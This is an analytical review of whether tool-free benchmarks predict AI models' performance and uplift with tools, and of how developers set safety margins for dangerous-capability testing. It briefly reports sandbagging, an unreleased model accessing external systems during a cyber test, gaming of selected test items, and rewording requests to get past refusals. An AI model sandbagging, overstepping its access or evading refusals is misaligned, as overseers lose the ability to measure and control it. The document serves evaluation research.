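Tests without tools predict models' rankings and scores with tools much better than they predict how much each model will gain. Developers would like to rely on such predictions because testing a model with tools costs far more than asking it questions. *PACE* (Song, Sutawika et al., 2026) estimates that Claude Sonnet 4.5 costs $1.19 per task on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real bug reports that an agent must resolve by repairing the project's code. A question from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, costs 0.6 cents with the same model.

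### Why a good prediction of scores can miss the uplift

Suppose four models get the following invented scores.

| Model | Unaided (%) | With the tool (%) | Uplift (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 52 | 12 |
| B | 50 | 55 | 5 |
| C | 60 | 74 | 14 |
| D | 70 | 78 | 8 |

The models rank in the same order with and without the tool, and the correlation between their two scores is 0.95, where 1 would mean a perfect straight line. But the correlation between unaided score and uplift is −0.10. Unaided scores therefore predict tool-assisted scores fairly well, but not which model gains most from the tool.

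The straight line that best fits these scores is p₁ = 11.4 + 0.97p₀, which predicts the tool-assisted scores with an average error of 3.1 points. Subtracting the known unaided score from each prediction gives a predicted uplift with the same error. That error is small compared with the 26-point range of tool-assisted scores, but large compared with the 9-point range of uplifts. The line predicts an uplift of between 9.3 and 10.2 points for every model, while the true uplifts range from 5 to 14. Guessing the average uplift of 9.75 points for all four models would be almost as accurate, with an average error of 3.25 points.

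A high correlation between scores with and without a tool is easy to get when models differ more in ability than in how much they gain from the tool. Even a tool that changed no model's score would produce a perfect correlation.

Real scores can show the same pattern. For the five models listed above from Fatahi Bayat and colleagues' mathematics test, scores with and without the interpreter correlate at 0.87, while unaided scores and uplift correlate at −0.05.

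On Humanity's Last Exam, however, the unaided score predicts uplift well. Stronger models gained less: across the seven models for which R&D World and Vellum give both scores, the correlation between unaided score and uplift is −0.93. Six of the seven are Claude models, which presumably had similar training in tool use, and among those six the correlation is still −0.82. Chance accounts for a little of this, since any luck that raises an unaided score lowers the measured uplift by the same amount. Even so, it seems uplift can be predicted when the models are closely related and the tools mostly supply what the weaker ones lack.

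### Observational scaling laws

Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, used scores on ordinary tests to try to predict how well models would perform as agents. They collected the scores of 77 models on tests of knowledge, common sense, mathematics and programming. A model that does well on one of these tests usually does well on the others, so a few numbers per model can capture most of the information in its scores. They calculated these numbers with principal component analysis, which replaces many correlated scores with a few weighted sums. Three sums captured about 97% of the variation between models, and one of them, roughly a measure of general ability, captured nearly 80% alone.

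They then assumed that the log-odds of success on a harder task depend on these sums in a straight line:

ln(p/(1 − p)) = α + β₁S₁ + β₂S₂ + β₃S₃.

Here S₁, S₂ and S₃ are the model's three summary scores, and the researchers estimated α and the βs from models that had already done the task. The curve for p is S-shaped, so it can fit even a task where performance seems to jump suddenly in a small sample of models.

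For agents, they used AgentBench and AgentBoard, two collections of multi-step tasks. They fitted the curve to the weaker models and closely predicted the scores of the top tenth. This was a real extrapolation, because the top models scored more than ten points higher than the models used for the fit. But the top tenth was just GPT-4 and Claude 2 on AgentBench, and GPT-4 alone on AgentBoard. Three close predictions about two models are too few to show how often the method fails.

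The study has much more data on step-by-step prompting, which is the nearest it comes to predicting uplift. The researchers gave models school mathematics problems in two ways, with worked examples that showed the reasoning and with examples that gave only the answers. They fitted one curve to each set of scores, using 47 weaker models, and both curves predicted the scores of 30 stronger models fairly accurately. The difference between the two curves is a forecast of the gain. With primes marking the curve for step-by-step prompting, the gain in log-odds is

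(α′ − α) + (β₁′ − β₁)S₁ + (β₂′ − β₂)S₂ + (β₃′ − β₃)S₃.

If the primed βs are larger, more capable models gain more. The gain from step-by-step prompting grew with capability, especially for models that were good at general knowledge and programming. Choosing the most common of five step-by-step answers raised scores further, but this additional gain grew less with capability.

This method would be useful for tools, but it needs more than unaided scores. Ruan and colleagues could forecast the gain for strong models only because they had already measured it on weaker ones. The gain from step-by-step prompting is also easier to predict than the gain from a tool, because the model only has to write ordinary text. And the method gives the same forecast for any two models with the same three summary scores, so it can't capture differences in tool skill that ordinary tests miss.

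### PACE

Song and colleagues predict agent scores from individual questions instead of whole tests. For each agentic benchmark, they choose 100 questions from a pool of about 44,000 in 19 inexpensive benchmarks. They choose some because models that answer them correctly tend to rank higher as agents. Others must also reflect the main ways models differ across the whole pool. A regression then predicts a model's agent score from its results on the 100 questions.

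To test the method, the researchers left out one of 14 models, chose the items and fitted the regression using the other 13, and predicted the missing model's score. They repeated this for every model.

| Benchmark | Average error (points) | Rank correlation | Pairs in the right order (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA (general research tasks) | 5.8 | 0.79 | 83 |
| SWE-bench Verified (bug repair) | 2.1 | 0.67 | 79 |
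| SWE-bench Multimodal (bug repair with images) | 2.2 | 0.89 | 85 |
| SWT-bench (writing tests that expose a bug) | 5.1 | 0.89 | 90 |
| Average | 3.8 | 0.81 | 84 |

Whether an error of 3.8 points is small depends on how far apart the models' scores are. Song and colleagues also tried lasso, a standard regression method that drops most of its inputs. At its most restrictive setting, its predictions had no rank correlation with the real scores on average, but they were off by only 7.5 points. PACE's error is therefore about half that of an uninformative prediction.

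The improvement is smaller on SWE-bench Verified, where PACE had its smallest error but was worst at ranking the models. Lasso at its best setting had an average error of just 2.8 points there, but a rank correlation of only 0.15. The 14 models' scores must have been close together, so almost any sensible guess would have been close to them.

Leaving out one model at a time is also a fairly easy test. Eleven of the 14 models have a closely related model from the same developer in the set, so when the researchers left out Claude Opus 4.6, for example, they could still use data from Claude Opus 4.5. All the agent scores came from one harness, OpenHands, and rankings often change between harnesses.

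The pool also includes some tool use, in a benchmark that checks whether a model writes correct function calls. That benchmark doesn't account for much of the result. It supplied between 7 and 12 of the 100 items for each of three agentic benchmarks and none for SWT-bench, where PACE put the most pairs of models in the right order.

Some of the chosen items are odd. SWE-bench Verified contains only text and code, but 63 of the 100 items used to predict scores on it come from visual puzzles and questions about web pages. The researchers suggest that these items separate the strongest models well. This link could easily break, because training a model on visual puzzles could raise its predicted score without making it any better at repairing code. Song and colleagues warn that developers could game the test this way if the chosen items became known.

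PACE can't say anything about uplift, because these agentic benchmarks have no meaningful unaided score to subtract.

### A forecast for January 2026

Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) forecast agent scores from release dates and ratings on Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two models' responses and vote for the better one. They used a line to relate the leading models' ratings to their release dates, and an S-shaped curve to relate ratings to benchmark scores. When they tried this method on six older benchmarks without tools, using only data available at earlier dates, the typical error for leading models was 9.5 points.

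For January 2026, they forecast a success rate on SWE-bench Verified of 54% with a simple harness, which has a command shell, Python and a file editor, and 87% with the best harness anyone had built. The gap reflects how much testers could gain through elicitation, the work of getting the best performance out of a model. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored about 33% in the simple harness and 62.2% in the best public one. In the forecasts, models in the simple harness reach 90% in January 2028, almost two years after models in the best one.

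The lower forecast was probably too low. *APTBench* (Qin, Xi and colleagues, 2025) collected scores from developers' reports, and the best models in its sample, most of them tested in OpenHands, had already passed 60%. OpenHands is a general-purpose harness but a more elaborate one than Pimpale's, so the comparison isn't exact. The higher forecast was probably somewhat too high, since Anthropic reported 80.9% for Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025. Pimpale and colleagues had warned that their forecasts might be too low because their method ignored the recent move towards models that reason at length before answering.

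An error of several points is respectable for a forecast made almost a year ahead, but the target was an easy one. The forecast covered only the best score any model would reach by a certain date. It didn't need to predict which model would reach it, or how a better harness would change any particular model's score.

### General tests of base models

Qin and colleagues present the clearest evidence that ordinary tests can fail to predict scores with tools. For a dozen models, they compared scores on general tests before final training with scores as agents afterwards. Most correlations were weak, and most were negative. Six models that scored between 86 and 88 on MMLU differed by as much as 30 points on SWE-bench Verified. GLM-4.5 scored below 80 on a test of school mathematics but repaired code about as well as DeepSeek-V3.1 and Kimi K2, which had scored above 92.

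The narrow range of the general scores explains some of this. If the correlation across a wide range of models were 0.8, it would fall to about 0.3 in a group whose general scores were a quarter as spread out, even if the underlying relationship were the same. A narrow range alone wouldn't make a correlation negative, but chance could, because there are at most 12 models, and fewer for some tests.

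The timing of the tests probably matters too. The general scores came from base models, which had not yet been trained to follow instructions and use tools. That training can change a great deal, as ReTool's results showed, so two base models with equal scores can become very different agents if their developers train them differently. Prediction was easier in PACE because it tested finished models.

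The researchers' own solution was to write better questions, both multiple-choice and short-answer, from records of agents and people completing real tasks. In one kind, the model sees the commands used so far to install a program and has to give the next one. In another, it sees a partly finished bug repair and has to say which step should follow. The model doesn't run anything, but it has to make the kind of decision an agent makes.

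Scores on these questions correlated much more strongly with later performance on SWE-bench Verified. Some of the bug-repair questions came from the same large collection of bugs as SWE-bench Verified, which might explain part of the stronger correlation. But scores on a separate set of questions about web research also correlated strongly with the bug-repair scores. A test without tools seems able to predict agent performance quite well if it asks about planning and choosing actions.

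### DISSECT

Tasks with tools usually differ from tasks without them in other ways too. *Same Biology, Different Scores* describes DISSECT, a set of nine biology and biosecurity tasks designed to avoid this problem. It includes two matched pairs of tasks with the same scientific content, where only one task in each pair requires the model to run code. Some models had nearly perfect scores without code but scored almost zero when they had to run it. The ranking of the models could also change.

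A simple calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose a task requires both knowledge of biology and working code, and success at one is independent of success at the other. A model that knows the answer 95% of the time but gets its code to work only 10% of the time will score 9.5%. One that knows the answer 80% of the time and gets its code to work 90% of the time will score 72%. A test without code would rank the first model higher, even though it does much worse on the full task. The ranking would be right if both models were equally good with code, or if the one that knew more biology were also the better programmer. Predictions from unaided scores assume that something like one of these conditions holds.

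DISSECT is too small to show how common such reversals are. It has only two matched pairs, so one badly worded instruction or one missing software package could change a model's position. DISSECT describes its evidence as preliminary.

Refusals complicate the result further. The researchers noticed models refusing a task when they had a tool and answering it when they didn't. If a benchmark counts refusals as wrong answers, a model that refuses a task gets the same score as one that can't do it, and some of the drop in scores may come from refusals. The difference hardly matters to a biologist who needs the work done, but it matters a lot to someone trying to find out whether a model could help make a weapon, because rewording a request might get past a refusal but wouldn't give the model a skill it lacks.

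DISSECT also differs from most measurements of uplift by requiring the model to use code. Dramatic collapses are probably rarer where code is optional, but smaller ones can still occur. The researchers found that having code tools could make models do worse on reasoning-heavy tasks.

### Separate tests of planning and tool use

If unaided scores fail as predictors because they leave out skill at using tools, measuring that skill separately should improve the predictions. *How Do Agent Harnesses Create Value?* (Zhang, Xu and Chen, 2026) tested this idea with six models working as customer-service agents for an online shop. The models used tools to look up orders, arrange exchanges and issue refunds, and a hidden check determined whether each of the 1,547 runs had succeeded.

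The researchers first predicted success from the model's score on an ordinary benchmark and three measures of how complicated the task was. They then added results from separate tests of planning, noticing failures and coordinating tools. In each round, they fitted the prediction to five models and tested it on the sixth.

The predictions were judged by AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen successful run gets a higher predicted probability of success than a randomly chosen failed one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect prediction gives 1. The extra tests raised AUC from 0.734 to 0.744 and the share of variation explained from 15.2% to 15.4%. Ability scores from the models' own earlier runs lowered AUC to 0.715.

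This is weaker evidence against the idea than it looks, because some of the separate tests were unreliable. When Zhang and colleagues split each test in half and compared the results, the planning test scored 0.97 for reliability, where 1 is perfect. The test of noticing failures averaged 0.76, but ranged from −0.74 to 0.93 depending on how they split it. The test of tool coordination, the closest measure of tool competence, reached only 0.35 even after they added harder questions, because many of its scores were already at the maximum. Its results were therefore mostly noise. Six models are also very few for estimating the effects of three abilities.

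The study also seems to include a clear case of two models that started with nearly the same score but gained different amounts from help. In a separate experiment, a Qwen model and a Kimi model succeeded in 10.2% and 11.6% of runs without extra help. Each model then received either a written plan for the task or a jumble of words of the same length. Qwen's success rate was 13.3 points higher with the plan than with the jumble, while Kimi's was 1.4 points lower.

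The contrast mostly disappears when runs with the plan are compared with runs that had no added text. Qwen then gained 8.5 points and Kimi 5.8. The jumbled text seems to have lowered Qwen's score a little and raised Kimi's, but each model had only 60 to 70 runs per condition, so both changes could be due to chance. A plan is not a tool, but in tests of tools, too, a small change in the baseline can make two similar gains look very different.

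### Choosing tests that predict tool use

A developer may want to predict a model's tool use long before training ends. In *Predicting Emergent Tool Use in LLMs Before It Emerges*, Zhang, Yan and colleagues (a different team from the one above) looked for ordinary tasks that could serve as early indicators. They considered 42 tasks that didn't involve tools, including general exams, reading comprehension, translation and mathematics.

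They rated each task on alignment and consistency. Alignment measures how closely the task's scores follow tool-use scores across 34 existing models. To calculate consistency, they trained two groups of small models. Models in the first group were trained on different data from one another, while those in the second differed only in random aspects of training. Consistency is the variance of the task's scores in the first group divided by the variance in the second. With a ratio of 9, score differences in the first group would mostly reflect the data, but with a ratio of 1.2 they would mostly reflect chance.

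The researchers discarded tasks with low marks and gave the rest weights that increased with both alignment and consistency. To predict which of several models would become best at using tools, they added up each model's weighted scores from early in its training. The resulting rankings were consistently more accurate than those based on early training loss (the model's error in predicting text) or extrapolated scaling curves.

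Like PACE, this method works because it selects tests for their ability to predict agent performance instead of relying on a general exam. It also had favourable conditions, because the researchers gave every model the same short training in function calls before measuring tool use. This removed a difference that probably spoiled the predictions for Qin and colleagues' base models, which their developers had trained in different ways. The method also predicts only how the models rank, so it would work just as well whether tools helped all of them a lot or not at all.

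### Predicting success on single tasks

Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Psychometrics*, predict whether a coding agent will succeed on a particular task. They borrow a method from school examinations, where a student's chance of answering a question depends on the student's ability and the question's difficulty. For an agent, they split ability into one part for the model and one for the harness:

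ln(p/(1 − p)) = θ_model + θ_harness − β_task.

Suppose a task has difficulty 1 and a better harness raises θ_harness from 0 to 1. The chance of success rises from 27% to 50% for a model with ability 0, and from 73% to 88% for a model with ability 2. The gains are 23 and 15 percentage points, but both equal 1 in log-odds.

In other words, the formula assumes no interaction in log-odds. If this were true, uplift would be easy to predict. One could measure the effect of a new harness on a single model, as long as both scores were well away from 0% and 100%, and expect the same effect in log-odds on every other model.

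To test the formula, the researchers used it to predict results for combinations of models and harnesses they had left out, though each model and harness appeared elsewhere in the data. They did this on SWE-bench Verified and on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks. The predictions were better than those made by assuming that every agent had the average success rate for the task.

That comparison shows that knowing an agent's model and harness helps predict its score. It doesn't show that a harness helps every model equally, because the simple rule used for comparison ignores the agent. The formula would still beat that rule if a harness helped one model twice as much as another. Fatahi Bayat and colleagues' results suggest that Python interpreters don't help all models equally in mathematics, since o4-mini gained far more in log-odds than Gemini 2.5 Flash. Coding harnesses may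 have more uniform effects, since nearly all of them let the model read files, edit them and run commands.

Ge and colleagues also estimated the difficulty of tasks that no agent had tried, using the bug report, the surrounding code, a correct solution and the tests it must pass. These estimates predicted success better than an agent's average score did, so part of what makes a task hard for agents can be identified before they try it. However, their formula can't be used for a model or harness missing from the data, because there is no value of θ to add for it.

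To test directly whether the gain from a tool can be predicted, researchers would run many models with and without the same tool, fit a predictor on some of the models, and use it to predict the gains of the rest. Its error would need to be smaller than the error from assuming that every model gains the average amount.

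## Tools a model has not been tested with

Developers decide how to release a model before they know what tools people will connect to it, and they can't test it with tools that don't exist yet. They have to judge what it could do from tests they can run now, and tests without tools are the easiest to run.

### What the case for unaided tests assumes

Anyone who thinks unaided tests are enough has to accept three premises:

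1. Performance with a tool depends on abilities that the unaided tests measure.
2. The relation between unaided and tool-assisted scores for past models and tools also holds for new ones.
3. The testers know which steps of a task the new tool will take over.

The premise about abilities is well supported. A model with a tool still has to understand the task, plan, and interpret what the tool returns, and ordinary tests require all of these abilities. This is probably why PACE could correctly predict which of two models was the better agent for 84% of pairs, using questions that cost little to run.

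Ordinary tests miss much of a model's skill with tools. o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash were level on competition mathematics without an interpreter but not with one, and when they had to run code, some models in DISSECT scored almost zero on biology they knew. A developer could partly fix this by testing tool skill separately, with a made-up tool and a manual for it. GPT-4 used Emerald Cloud Lab's unfamiliar programming language after reading the documentation, which suggests that some of the skill carries over to new tools. The skill doesn't carry over completely, since Qwen3-8B usually called a calculator when it needed one but often failed to search when it needed to.

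The best evidence for a stable relation between the two kinds of score is successful forecasts, such as Ruan and colleagues' forecast of GPT-4's scores as an agent. But that forecast relied on weaker models' agent scores on the same tasks. No model has a score with a new tool yet, so a tester has to use the curve from an older tool, and a search engine's curve may be of very little use for predicting scores with a protein-design program.

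The relation can also change as models improve. Davidson and colleagues observe that larger models often gain more from improvements made after training, and they expect further improvements to start working as models grow. Claude Opus 4.6 gained nothing from a Python harness on the ARC-AGI-3 game BP35, but the later GPT-5.6 Sol finished every level as a coding agent. Extrapolating from the Opus result would have led a tester to predict no gain for later models. On Humanity's Last Exam, by contrast, the gain from tools shrank as models improved, so testers can't correct their forecasts by always adjusting them in the same direction.

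Testers can often tell which steps a tool will take over. A calculator will do the arithmetic, and a reaction predictor will predict the reactions. When a tool does nearly the whole task, its own accuracy is a good forecast of how accurate any model that can call it will be, as ChemToolAgent's results on reaction products showed.

People keep inventing tools, which makes the gain from them hard to predict. Wilke attributes most of Claude's high hit rate in protein design to ESMFold2, a program that was new at the time. If that is right, a test with older software would have given a much lower hit rate. New tools can also add steps, since the model has to choose a tool, call it and read the output. ChemToolAgent's exam scores mostly fell when it had tools.

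Listing the steps in advance is even harder when a model writes its own tools, because the model decides during the task what to hand over to code, as GPT-6 Astra did in a maze game. This also makes testing easier in one respect, because a test with a plain code interpreter already includes the benefit of any tool the model can write, even one the testers never thought of. The test doesn't cover tools the model can't write during a task, such as a private database, a laboratory robot or a neural network that took weeks to train.

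### Measuring the steps that remain

A more careful approach is to break the task into steps, work out which ones the new tool would do, and measure the model on the rest. Suppose a company is about to release a program that finds possible ways to synthesize a molecule, which leaves four steps to the model. The success rates here are invented.

| Step left to the model | Success rate (%) |
|---|---|
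| Identify the right molecule from the request | 95 |
| Write a valid call to the planner | 90 |
| Choose a practical route from those it returns | 80 |
| Pass on the chosen route without mistakes | 99 |

Testers can measure all four before the program is available. For example, they can check the model's calls against a draft manual and ask chemists to prepare sets of routes for the model to choose from. Qin and colleagues test models in much the same way, by showing a model a half-finished repair and asking what to do next.

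If the steps succeed or fail independently, the model completes

0.95 × 0.90 × 0.80 × 0.99 = 0.68,

or 68% of the tasks. This assumes that the planner always returns at least one practical route. If it does so only 90% of the time, the figure drops to 61%.

The estimate is also uncertain because the success rate of each step is uncertain. With 100 trials of each step, the 95% range for the whole task is about 59% to 76%. Most of that uncertainty comes from the step of choosing a route, and improving that step would also help most. Raising its success rate from 80% to 90% would raise the total to 76%, while perfecting the last step would add less than one percentage point.

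Real failures often share a cause. Suppose half the requests are for familiar molecules, on which the model never fails. On the other half, which are for unfamiliar molecules, it succeeds at the four steps 90%, 80%, 60% and 98% of the time. The average success rate for each step is the same as before, but the model now completes 71% of the tasks because its failures cluster on the unfamiliar molecules.

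With these averages, the overall success rate must be between 64% and 80%. It is 64% if no two failures occur on the same task, because the overall failure rate is then the sum of the four failure rates, 36%. It is 80% if the other steps fail only on tasks where the model also chooses a bad route.

Shared causes matter far more on long tasks. If a model has a 90% chance of completing each step, independently of the others, it finishes 12% of 20-step tasks. If it is instead perfect on half the tasks and has an 80% chance of completing each step on the other half, its average per step is still 90%, but it finishes 51% of the tasks.

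All these figures assume that a step is as easy in a full run as in a separate test. It may be harder in a full run because the context is longer or because an earlier answer was correct but awkward to work with. If the last three success rates in the synthesis example each fell by five points, the overall success rate would be 57%, below the 64% limit.

The chance to retry pushes the estimate up. The figures below return to independent steps and assume that a perfect checker catches every failure.

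| Retries allowed | Tasks completed (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 68 |
| One retry of the whole task | 90 |
| One retry of each step, if half the failures would recur | 83 |
| One retry of each step, if retries are independent | 95 |

The third row describes a model that misunderstands some steps and repeats the same mistake when it retries. Sometimes it can't retry at all, for instance if a mistake uses up the only sample. A tester therefore has to know the conditions the model will work under, such as whether it can retry, as well as how good it is at each step.

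Step rates can also support a claim that a model can't do something. In a single attempt, a model can't complete a task more often than it completes the hardest step. If the planner didn't exist and the model found a workable route only 2% of the time, it would complete at most 2% of the syntheses, however good it was at everything else. But if someone then released a planner, the same model would complete 68% of them. A safety argument that relies on one weak step therefore also needs evidence that nobody will soon build a tool for that step.

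The method can still give a wrong estimate if the list of steps is incomplete or the model finds a way to do the task without some of them. Testers can get some idea of how often this happens by applying the method to a tool they already have and comparing the estimate with the model's actual score.

### Margins for later improvements

These estimates matter most in practice for safety testing. Developers test whether a model could help someone do serious harm, and choose its safeguards partly based on the results. If a tool that appears a year later makes the model much more capable, those safeguards may be too weak.

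Davidson and colleagues recommend testing for dangerous abilities with the best tools, prompts and harnesses available. They credit this advice to Kinniment and colleagues at METR, which evaluates AI models. They think even a thorough test gives only a lower bound on what a model can do, because later improvements may add to its abilities. They therefore propose a safety buffer, where developers introduce protective measures at a level of capability below the one they consider dangerous.

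They reason partly from cost, and estimate that the computing for GPT-4's training cost around $50 million. Adapting a model after training typically takes less than 1% of the original computation, and sometimes less than 0.01%. For a model like GPT-4, that is less than $500,000 and less than $5,000 respectively. Many organisations can therefore improve a leading model, although very few can train one.

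A developer can build in a buffer by lowering the pass mark. Davidson and colleagues cite Anthropic's 2023 policy, which counted a task as passed if the model succeeded 10% of the time, and a threshold as reached if the model passed at least half the tasks.

Whether a 10% pass mark leaves enough room depends on the tool. A model with a 9% success rate just misses it. If a tool helped that model as much as Python helped GPT-OSS-120B on ARC-AGI-2 (1.71 in log-odds), it would succeed 35% of the time. If the tool helped as much as specialised software helped GPT-4o predict reaction products (3.26 in log-odds), it would succeed 72% of the time. For a developer who worries only about models that succeed at least half the time, the 10% mark would be low enough for the first tool but much too high for the second.

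A low pass mark also requires more testing. Testers need 29 straight failures on a task to be 95% confident that the model is below the mark.

To set the margin properly, a developer would need to forecast how much later improvements will add. Two researchers attempted such a forecast as part of risk-assessment work at the organisation SaferAI. They released it as background to experiments they had not yet run, and warned that it contained untidy conceptual choices and a lot of guesswork, some of it poorly justified. It is better read as a research plan than as a basis for choosing a margin.

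Davidson and colleagues estimated that most of the improvements they studied helped as much as a more than fivefold increase in training computation on the benchmarks where they helped, but they had too little data to show how several improvements combine. Two fivefold gains would equal a 25-fold gain if they multiplied fully, or little more than a fivefold gain if both fixed the same mistakes. The researchers suspect that returns diminish. They also think some techniques, such as choosing the most common of many answers, may give only a one-time gain, while models could still learn to use many more tools and get more practice with them.

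### What developers and the EU require

A frontier safety policy sets out which abilities a company considers dangerous, how it tests for them and what it will do if it finds them. METR introduced the idea in 2023, according to its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, which lists twelve developers that have published such a policy. The policies differ a good deal in how much they specify about tools.

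The most explicit rule is the European Union's, in the safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025), which applies to developers that sign it. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), signatories must use elicitation methods that are at least state of the art and that match both what potential misusers could achieve and how the developer expects people to use the model. The code's examples of what to adjust include tools, scaffolding, fine-tuning and the amount of computation the model can use while it answers. Since the standard is the state of the art, the required testing should grow as tools and harnesses improve.

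Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) commits the company to "seek to apply appropriate scaffolding, inference compute, and other augmentations" in its tests. The aim is to assess the systems people will probably build with a model as well as the model itself. DeepMind concedes that outsiders may work much harder than it does to draw out a model's abilities, and gives this as a reason for conservative tests. For AI research, however, it doesn't expect anyone to try much harder than it does, so it may also judge a model by how much DeepMind's own research has sped up.

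OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) includes tools in some of its definitions. Its highest level of concern is Critical, and one version of that threshold for cybersecurity describes what a "tool-augmented model" can do without human help. In September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that Astra was its first model to reach that level, meaning that it has the abilities in question "with the right tools and access". A test without tools could hardly have shown this. The framework also covers sandbagging, in which a model does worse on a test than it would in real use. If this happens, OpenAI plans to find an elicitation method that overcomes the problem, or else to assume a conservative upper bound on what the model can do.

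Anthropic's current *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has no specific rule on tools or elicitation. In it, the company promises regular reports on the evidence and "significant effort" to investigate the case for risk. Earlier versions were more detailed. The original testing method included figures such as 1% of compute for elicitation and a sixfold buffer for further scaling. In October 2024, Anthropic replaced these with general requirements to match the efforts it expected from adversaries and to estimate informally how further scaling and research would change the results. It said the science of evaluation was not mature enough to predict how large the buffer should be.

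Anthropic had also found the old rules hard to follow. Anthropic (2026) acknowledges in its history of the policy that some of its evaluations lacked basic elicitation techniques, such as having the model reason step by step or picking the best of several answers. In one domain, the company had not designed its evaluations to establish the sixfold buffer. It judged the risk from both lapses to be small. Davidson and colleagues' estimates suggest that no fixed buffer would have worked well, since several improvements produced gains of more than a factor of 20 on some benchmarks and much smaller gains on others.

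DeepMind's margin has no fixed size. The company sets "alert thresholds" designed to warn it if a model may reach a dangerous level before the next full assessment. If progress speeds up, the company may test more often or move the thresholds. It may also update a threshold after a model has reached it, if it judges that the model is still far from dangerous and the risks are acceptable. Outsiders would struggle to tell whether such an update was a sensible correction or a way to explain away a warning. A commentary, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, criticises the framework for relying on internal judgment with limited external accountability.

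OpenAI comes closest to what Davidson and colleagues proposed. A passage quoted in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* treats any single round of elicitation as a lower bound on a model's capabilities. The company plans to run lighter tests that can keep up with frequent releases, and more rigorous "deep dives" less often. These rules may soon change. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was preparing another version of the framework, and that an unreleased model had accessed external systems during an internal cybersecurity test. More generally, a realistic test with tools can give a model real opportunities to do harm.

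The rules on retesting don't clearly cover a powerful new tool for an existing model. DeepMind fully assesses a new frontier model before first releasing it. It repeats the assessment for a later version only if that version is materially more capable and the increase could undermine the case that its risks are acceptable. An unchanged model with a new tool doesn't meet that description, although DeepMind also monitors models after release and may run its early-warning tests more often.

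Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months that covers all its publicly available models, so the effects of a new tool should eventually appear there. Between reports, it publishes a further analysis if it releases a significantly more capable model or finds that an internal model poses significantly greater risks. The 2024 version of the policy addressed later improvements more directly by calling for comprehensive testing after a fourfold increase in effective compute or six months of accumulated improvements made after training.

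### How wide the margin should be

The main argument for a wide margin is that failing to restrict a dangerous model does far more harm than restricting a harmless one. If it does 100 times as much harm, restrictions are worthwhile whenever the chance that the model is dangerous exceeds about 1%, and tests that leave out future tools can rarely show that the chance is lower than that.

Testers also miss gains that are already available. OpenAI nearly tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public ARC-AGI-3 games just by changing how the harness handled memory. Capabilities may also improve unevenly. In 2024, Anthropic said its missing buffer posed little risk, partly because capabilities were improving fairly smoothly with scale. Its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists possible sudden changes in relevant capabilities with scale as a limitation of its assessment of misaligned models.

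There are also good reasons to think that wide margins exaggerate the danger. Many tools add little or nothing, as Google's researchers found with early models. Many improvements help only in a narrow domain, and some take much more computation. Davidson and colleagues, who note the narrowness, describe one method that had a model organise its work as an agent and used about 80 times as much computation per problem, though they point out that a single user could still easily afford this. Too much caution can also hinder useful work. Anthropic's block on protein design in Claude Fable 5, for example, also stops people who want to develop drugs.

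Margins can also accumulate unintentionally. In the synthesis example, the top of the 95% range for the whole task was 76%. A cautious tester who takes the top of the range for each step and multiplies those figures would get 84%. Adding a low pass mark and a buffer for future tools would move the estimate even further from what the model is likely to do.

Comparing a model with what people could do anyway can also exaggerate its contribution. OpenAI's High threshold for biological and chemical risks, one level below Critical, is based on how much a model helps a novice compared with the tools available in 2021. One of Anthropic's thresholds similarly uses a world with only the best AI models of 2023 as its baseline. Fixed dates stop the standard from slipping as AI improves. But if a specialised program released in 2026 provides most of the help, its contribution may be counted as the language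 model's. Restricting the model would then do little good if people could run the program without it.

Gains from tools are so uneven that a single margin would be too wide for most tasks and too narrow for a few. A better approach is to set each task's margin according to the steps that hold the model back. The margin should be wide if software developers are already working on the hardest step, but a narrower one may do if that step is slow physical work that no tool is likely to take over soon.

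Davidson and colleagues add that a developer may need a smaller buffer if it monitors how people use its model and can cut off risky uses. This works for a model that runs on the developer's own servers. Once people have downloaded a model's weights, the developer can't see what tools they connect to the model or withdraw it, so the buffer it set before release has to allow for any tool they might connect.
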